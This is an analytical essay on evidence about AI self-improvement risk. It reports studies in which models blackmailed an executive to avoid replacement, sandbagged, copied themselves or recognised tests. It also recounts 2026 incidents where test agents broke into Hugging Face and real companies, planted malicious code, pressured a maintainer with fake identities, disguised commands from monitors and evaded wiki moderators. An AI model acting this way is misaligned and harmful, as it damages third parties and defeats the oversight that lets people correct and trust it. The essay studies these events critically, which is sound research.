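Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, gave models a stronger reason to disobey. Each of 16 models from several companies worked as an email agent at an invented firm, with instructions to pursue a particular goal. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon with one that had a different goal, and that the executive was having an affair.

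Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced the blackmail but did not end it. When the models faced neither a conflict over goals nor a threat of replacement, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared.

Ambiguous instructions are a weaker explanation here than in Palisade's test, because blackmail is clearly not part of an email agent's job. But the scenario was highly artificial. It placed the threat, the secret and the deadline close together and left the model few other ways to protect its goal, so a model trained on human stories might have produced blackmail because it fit the plot. The rates show that these models could resort to blackmail under pressure, but they don't measure how often the models would do so in an office. Anthropic said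 at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

Air and colleagues cite two studies in which models tried to copy themselves. In a 2025 study, more than half the models tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and were under operational pressure. In a 2024 study, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced.

It is again hard to tell why an agent copies itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which agents have to keep a service running under changing demand, and another in which an automatic process repeatedly shuts services down to free up resources. Starting another copy is an ordinary way to keep a service running, so an agent that does so may be doing its job well. It would be a warning sign if the agent carried on after someone had set a limit on copies or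 told it to stop. By late 2025, the AI Security Institute had found no evidence of models replicating spontaneously.

### When models recognise a test

Good behavior in a test is less reassuring if the model could detect that it was being tested. In RepliBench's tests of self-copying, some models identified their surroundings as simulated and then refused to continue. Others reported finishing a task when they had done nothing. Both kinds of run count as failures, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

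Recognising tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, but recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. All the misbehaviour then comes from the remaining tenth, where the rate is 10%. 10% would be the better estimate of how often it misbehaves in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise.

Anthropic's blackmail study offers some evidence of such an effect. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55% of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was being tested. The comparison isn't a proper experiment, because the researchers did not assign runs to the two groups, and what a model writes about its beliefs may not match what drives its behaviour. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a more direct check. Researchers suppressed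 internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute found that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to escape automatic monitoring. It then searched more than 2,700 records of its own past tests for signs that models had sandbagged without being told to. It found no written reasoning that mentioned an intention to underperform, but in a few cases models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently.

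Even if the search missed nothing, finding no cases in 2,700 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.1%. At that rate, a company running a million agent sessions a day would have about a thousand cases daily. The search also relied on models writing down their intentions, and the Institute acknowledges that models might deliberately underperform in ways its monitors cannot detect.

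## Company records of AI speeding up AI research

A test can show that an AI system writes fast training code or designs a poor training method, but not whether the system helps a company finish its next model sooner. The company may lose the time it saves on one step waiting for chips, reviews or decisions. Only records of real work over many months, which the companies keep, can show the overall effect.

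METR has tried to measure the effect from outside the companies. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers did a randomly chosen set of tasks with AI tools and the rest without. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. METR later ran a second trial with newer tools, but developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they might have had to do them unaided. METR (2026) concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound, and that it was missing data on the people who use AI most.

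AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down how much AI speeds up their research. Customers and investors will pay more for a product that speeds up research. Anthropic's essay on self-improvement appeared days after the company filed to go public, and Tom's Hardware points out that its figures are self-reported and unaudited. But Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubled pace of progress, so the company benefits from a figure just below two, and details of how AI speeds up its research could help competitors. Readers therefore can't correct for self-interest simply by assuming every figure is too high.

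### Anthropic's own figures

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase. In May 2026, it wrote more than 80%. By September 2026, the share was over 90%, according to Anthropic's October securities filing (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*).

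These shares overstate the acceleration because writing code is only part of research, and engineers still direct and review what Claude writes. The shares also leave out Claude's help with other work, such as running experiments. A share becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. If an engineer types as much code as in 2024 and Claude adds the rest, total output is five times the old level when Claude's share is 80%, ten times at 90% and fifty times at 98%.

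Code per engineer has no such ceiling. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 and, according to the October filing, over 45 times as much in the third quarter. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The later figure must overstate it much more, unless productivity also rose about fivefold between the two quarters.

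In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what the eightfold figure would imply if each line were as good as the old ones and no wordier. In a standard economic model, a researcher's total output rises by

$$M^{\beta},$$

where *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. If that share was half, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times the research. By the same formula, 45 times the code would give 6.7 times the research, though it is much harder to believe that the extra code is equally valuable. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about level by mid-2026.

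Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have spent four years of an engineer's time on these fixes, so they had some value to the company, but probably much less than four years of work on its most important projects. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value for this reason. People who use AI for many quick, unimportant jobs will report a large gain in speed and a smaller one in value.

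In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 employees across its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes low-value extra work. But it relied on people's impressions of their own speed, which were badly wrong in METR's first trial. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, used in the company's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

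Anthropic expected the true productivity gain to be somewhat below fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that with a fourfold gain, Anthropic would be as well off if it lost all its AI tools but every technical employee got four hours of work done in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely. However, the poll leaves out useful projects that became worth trying only with AI, and it doesn't cover the stronger models that followed.

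Anthropic's most direct figure comes from its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, which may overstate Claude's share. Leading the work is also a looser standard than doing it without help.

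Even so, the 26% could understate how much AI speeds up the research. If Claude did 26% of the work alone and people moved to the other 74%, they would get at most 1.35 times as much done (1/0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead, and the estimate doesn't count that help.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much it uses AI agents and which tasks they can complete. The most dramatic figure is a 100-fold rise, within six months, in the share of its research compute used for AI coding. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less and can't keep growing like that for long. The rise also measures compute use rather than research output. A company that runs 100 times as many agents may get much more research from them, or a lot of unneeded code.

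The agents' success rates, such as 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, are closer to a measure of output. If people have to check every result to find the good ones, the agents save less time than the rate implies. But the rate excludes partial successes, which a researcher can often finish quickly. None of these figures measures how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

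METR tried to measure this at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The evaluators did not try the unreleased models themselves. They neither requested nor received access, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

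Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR compared how fast scores on it rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
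| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. It allows for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Changing the assumption about difficulty gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The benchmarks are also close to saturation, so they distinguish poorly between the newest models.

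METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's index may have understated the capabilities of its earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look faster than it was.

Later unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting acceleration more plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the public models alone could be read as showing one large jump with Mythos, with Anthropic otherwise keeping to its old pace. The later unreleased models don't fit that reading. METR dated each of them from the day most employees could use it, because it could then help build its successor.

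### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A company can improve its models faster by training them on more chips. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain an acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR had the internal figures and is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other factors had a large influence in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause. Brinsa reports that one researcher described trying many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

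Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that training compute is the wrong thing to rule out. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and a company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more. In the model he uses, by Ryan Greenblatt,

$$\text{software progress}\;\propto\;(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

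If AI multiplies labour tenfold and the company provides ten times the chips for experiments, the extra labour speeds up progress 3.5-fold and the extra chips speed it up another 2.8-fold. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra chips are counted separately.

Some of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, then in one sense AI caused the whole gain. But self-sustaining acceleration, by definition, continues while computing power stays fixed. Tadepalli's way of counting is therefore the right one for judging whether acceleration is self-sustaining, and it makes METR's 80% weaker evidence of that than it looks.

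In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work about 12-fold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how researchers can feel twelve times faster while their company's models improve only twice as fast, working backwards from the doubled pace. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

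AI progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better software. If software used to supply a fraction *w* of that progress and the overall rate doubles through software alone, software must improve 1 + 1/*w* times as fast as before. That is three times as fast if *w* was a half, and two and a half times if it was two-thirds. Improving software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows only as it did before, tripling the rate of software improvement requires nine times the labour.

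Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a range of four to nine. She then raises it to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the staff's 12-fold figure, but her estimate depends heavily on chips for experiments staying scarce, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If research compute had also tripled relative to its old path, three times the labour would have been enough.

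AI is still mostly helping people with their research. METR reports that AI systems can't yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the main conclusion. The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for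 Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The redactions matter most for METR's view of the coming year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders don't know which ones METR considered or how it dismissed them. The public evidence is that the newest internal models were still improving at the faster pace in October. This is evidence that no bottleneck had taken effect by then, but it is a much weaker reason to expect none within a year.

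Because so much is missing, METR's independence matters more than usual. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it could tell readers where a redaction affected them. It also disclosed that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

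### The threshold for a doubled pace

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to July 15, concluded that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident in this conclusion than before, and that its most concrete tests could no longer register improvements in the models. According to *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 62.8% on a further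 test made from the company's real research tasks, compared with 85% for its researchers. Anthropic said its models had not replaced its scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones.

METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

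METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but it gave readers little idea that the estimate was so close to the threshold or that the uncertainty extended well past it.

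When Anthropic went public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company had already crossed it. She may be right, but METR's figure of 1.9 may overstate the speedup as the policy defines it. METR compared the recent pace with an average that may include a slow period, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% above METR's baseline, the figure would be about 1.6. It is uncomfortable that a safety policy's main trigger depends on such choices, and that the company makes them itself.

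### What a doubled pace means for premise 2

Premise 2 is that self-improvement can become too fast for people to follow. At double its old pace, Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress in one year. That is hard on anyone writing rules or safety tests, but people could probably adjust if that pace lasted.

They would have much more trouble if the pace kept doubling. Three years at a steady doubled pace bring six years of progress at the old pace. If the pace is twice the old one in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, the same three years bring 14. METR's estimate is an average over roughly one year, so it can't distinguish between these cases. It also doesn't show that the process could sustain itself, since the company's chips, staff and money were all growing too. A company could double its pace without meeting the growth models' threshold, which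 is a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on the capability index.

The work is already hard to follow in places. An employee quoted in Anthropic's essay describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Outsiders are further behind, even METR, which had better access than almost anyone else outside the company. On November 5, 113 days after the cut-off date, METR published its view that the July 15 models might have crossed the threshold. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about seven and a half months.

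## Incidents in which AI agents acted outside human direction

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. Within two months, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a group of independent researchers had disclosed more cases of agents acting on real websites and computers without permission.

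Smaller incidents had come before. By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents had clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. In April, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview got out of a restricted test environment, contacted the researcher in charge and posted details of its escape online. Anthropic had told that model to try to escape, but the agents in the later cases had no such instruction.

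| | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into practice software, without internet access | Break into fictional networks, supposedly without internet access | Break into a practice network, with internet access | Apparently a timed test, with permission only to read web pages |
| What the agents did | Shared ways to cheat, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems | Broke into the systems of three real organisations | Tried to plant malicious code and deceive real people | Posted answers and tips for cheating |
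| Who noticed, and when | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI, nine days after the break-in began | Anthropic, up to three months later | AISI, after three days | Moderators, within weeks; outside researchers, after about three months |
| Who stopped it | Hugging Face shut the agents out; OpenAI ended the tests | Nobody intervened during the attacks; one model stopped by itself | AISI, within an hour of the alert | Apparently OpenAI |
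| Harm | Stolen credentials and private data | Stolen credentials and several hundred rows of company data | None found | Thousands of unwanted edits |
| When the public learned | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | July 30 | August 4 | Early September |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that required them to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on a sealed environment to contain them. Each agent was meant to work alone and offline. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

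On July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in an internal software store that the other agents could also reach. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Within hours, they had found a way to produce flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the flags. They looked for ways to get past this check, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

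Some agents refused to take part, including one that described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical". A different agent first reasoned that it should not harm a company outside the test, but carried on after another agent posted "GO".

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. Agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May 12, and a team at the company noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access later that month. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. OpenAI writes in its technical report that staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, saw that agents were using the software store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The new message board appeared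 the next day.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. It had found no tampering with its public models and data. On July 19, an alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, and the next day they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

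The agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds, The Decoder reports. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct what they had done. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own computers.

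OpenAI took ten days to shut everything down. After the alert, it stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 23, staff had reported that the whole family of models behind the attack was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version and shut it down too. The attack on Hugging Face was already over by then. The agents' messages had dwindled by July 13, after many of their runs ended, and METR doesn't know why so many ended at once.

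### Incidents in other cybersecurity tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real systems in six of the runs, or about one in 23,500. In each of the six, Claude had to find a flag on a fictional network, and its instructions said it had no internet access. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, believed the instructions were correct, but the connection was open.

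The three Claude models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it didn't stop for that reason in any of them.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Claude used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the network was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
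- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three cases that were not controlled experiments. The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins, so these might have stayed unknown if OpenAI's announcement had not prompted the search.

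AISI deliberately left the internet connection open in its test so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent left public offers of help for agents working on the same task, and later agents used the accounts it had set up. Cooperation between separate runs was therefore not limited to OpenAI's models.

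AISI noticed unusual outgoing traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began. It found no real-world harm but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because success depended on whether a person was paying attention.

### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also left messages for one another on the public web. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes about two months of activity on DseWiki, a largely dormant programming site that anyone can edit. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared tips for cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The first successful edit was on May 24, according to tbreak.

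CPO Magazine reports that the agents seemed to be taking a timed test in which they could read web pages but were not supposed to write on them. This account is based on the agents' posts, since only OpenAI has the records of their instructions and reasoning.

When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page. Some backup pages had names chosen so that the pages would survive if the moderators deleted in alphabetical order, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. This looks like resistance to correction, although the moderators were volunteers at an unrelated site and the agents had not been told to obey them. The edits stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down.

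OpenAI had not told the public about the wiki before September 5, when it acknowledged the incident after a Reuters investigation (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). The researchers soon found similar activity on at least 12 more websites, Fortune (2026) reported. Volunteers were still finding others when Axios published *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) on September 10.

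### Comparison with older control failures

Engineers who study industrial accidents would recognize much of what went wrong in these incidents. An analyst using STAMP/STPA, the control-loop method that Barrett and colleagues applied to AI in 2025, lists the orders a controller can give and asks how each could lead to harm. The controller may fail to give a necessary order, give a harmful one, give an order at the wrong time, or end one too soon.

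On June 27, OpenAI's staff should have ordered a stop to the ExploitGym run but did not. They paused the tests in early July but resumed them too soon. They had repaired the software store, but the model still had the habits it had learned in training.

In 2012, old code on one of the trading firm Knight Capital's servers sent out millions of unwanted orders, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody treated the emails as warnings.

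Anthropic's mistake resembled one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light there showed that a valve had received the signal to close. The operators assumed the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling while the reactor was losing water through the open valve. Anthropic likewise relied on a description of the test environment without checking whether the connection was closed.

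Unlike the valve and the trading program, OpenAI's agents looked for ways around their controls. They also tried to falsify the records used to monitor their actions. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small trials in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another.

The agents were trying to fool the scorer. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But investigators rely on the same transcripts to find out what agents have done, so a technique that fooled the scorer could also mislead people.

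OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack. Its staff must now pause an activity if they cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes. At the speed of the July attack, agents could take about 150 actions in that time. Nolan adds that the written reasoning of OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour, which would make such monitors less useful.

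### Early loss of control or badly run tests

In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, presents the Hugging Face attack as a sign of loss of control. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

Others blame the way the companies ran their tests. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the cases as the same. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a sealed environment, while Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so deliberately. Martin says that in all these cases nobody was monitoring the agents properly.

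A related and fair objection is that words such as "rogue" and "swarm" make badly configured software sound as if it has a will of its own. An agent that found the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!", but a model trained on human writing can produce that phrase without feeling excitement. Anthropic also saw no evidence in its cases that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. The agents were trying to complete tests that people had given them.

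In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, so the agents wrongly believed they could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also took unauthorised actions in runs where they had what they needed to solve it as intended.

On July 30, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By August 31, it had added two alignment problems to this explanation in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026): the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

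An experiment supports that second explanation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 practice tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws in its ordinary training contributed to the real incidents but has not shown this.

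The two explanations are compatible, since mistakes in the tests gave the agents the opportunity and training may have made them more likely to take it. OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT. The rates in these tests are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but the difference shows that preventing such attacks depends heavily on developers keeping these safeguards in place.

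None of the incidents meets the strict definition of loss of control, because the people responsible could still stop the agents once they knew what was happening. But operational control failed, because those people often didn't know or didn't act in time.

The incidents are most relevant to premise 3, about unintended aims and resistance to correction. The developers clearly did not want the agents to cheat on a test, and some agents knew they were exceeding their task. But their aims were narrow and short-lived, and there is little evidence that they resisted correction. The agents that rebuilt the message board after OpenAI erased it were new runs of the model, so they were not defending something they had lost.

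The support for premise 4 is also partial. Agents gained access to other organisations' computers, but Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself out, and OpenAI's account describes stolen credentials and data, not stolen weights. In these incidents, no AI system gained control of factories or robots, redesigned itself or trained a successor.

Two details matter for self-improvement. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that the training had rewarded the cheating. This is part of the process that Gong and colleagues warn about, although it happened within one model's development and people were running the training. On July 19, agents based on a different model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to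 OpenAI's software store. Removing a faulty model may not be enough if other models can find what it left behind.

### Official reactions and the testing exemption

In a letter to OpenAI on September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) accused the company's agents of a larger campaign to evade safeguards than it had disclosed, and criticised reported limits on independent auditing. Two members of the House of Representatives, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases like the Hugging Face attack. Ryan said the company refused to answer, according to Nolan. American law did not require OpenAI to disclose such incidents, and the company promised a voluntary reporting framework.

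The dispute over auditing concerns how independent METR's investigation was. Two METR staff members and one Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI, which set the investigation's scope and could redact non-public information. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts, but the attack on OpenAI's own systems was outside their remit. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting, but it stood by its conclusions. There was so much material that the investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, though they described the agents as often unreliable.

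European law is stricter, as the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, and it is unclear which deadline applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that thousands of messages on a wiki fit neither category well.

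It is debatable whether the Act covers the companies' tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is hard to say which rule applies to a test that was meant to stay isolated but reached real companies.

The exemption is easier to claim for the unreleased model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack than for models already on sale, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the exemption applies, the Act would regulate a model least before its release, when its developer knows the least about what it can do.

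## Expert surveys and forecasts

No experiment can measure how likely self-improving AI is to destroy humanity. The nearest substitute is to ask AI experts, or people who have forecast other events well, to estimate the probability. Numerical estimates make disagreements visible, because one person may use "a small risk" to mean one in ten and another to mean one in a million.

People who worry about AI may be more willing than others to answer a survey about its risks, and a small change in a question's wording can double the answer. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, whereas a weather forecaster can check whether it rained on 30% of the days when she gave a 30% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory from which to derive a figure. This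 is a strong argument against relying on any single number, but a weaker one against using comparisons, such as how much the same people raise their estimate of catastrophe when they assume that AI progress will be fast.

### What AI researchers say about extinction

The largest survey dates from late 2023, before AI agents did much research. The research group AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. Each answered one of three similar questions about the chance of human extinction or equally permanent and severe disempowerment.

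| Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of the event they were asked about above 10%. The second event in the table is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered each question, but the most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control made the disaster easier to imagine. A difference between 5% and 10% therefore means little in a survey like this. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

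The choice of people matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked people at a Harvard event on the subject a close variant of the first question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Many of them work in the field because they think the danger is large.

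Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to AI Impacts' questions and to its ties to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. They say speculation about this threat draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Experts can also understate the risk if they know how to build models but have thought little about how those models might escape control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas, and only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence.

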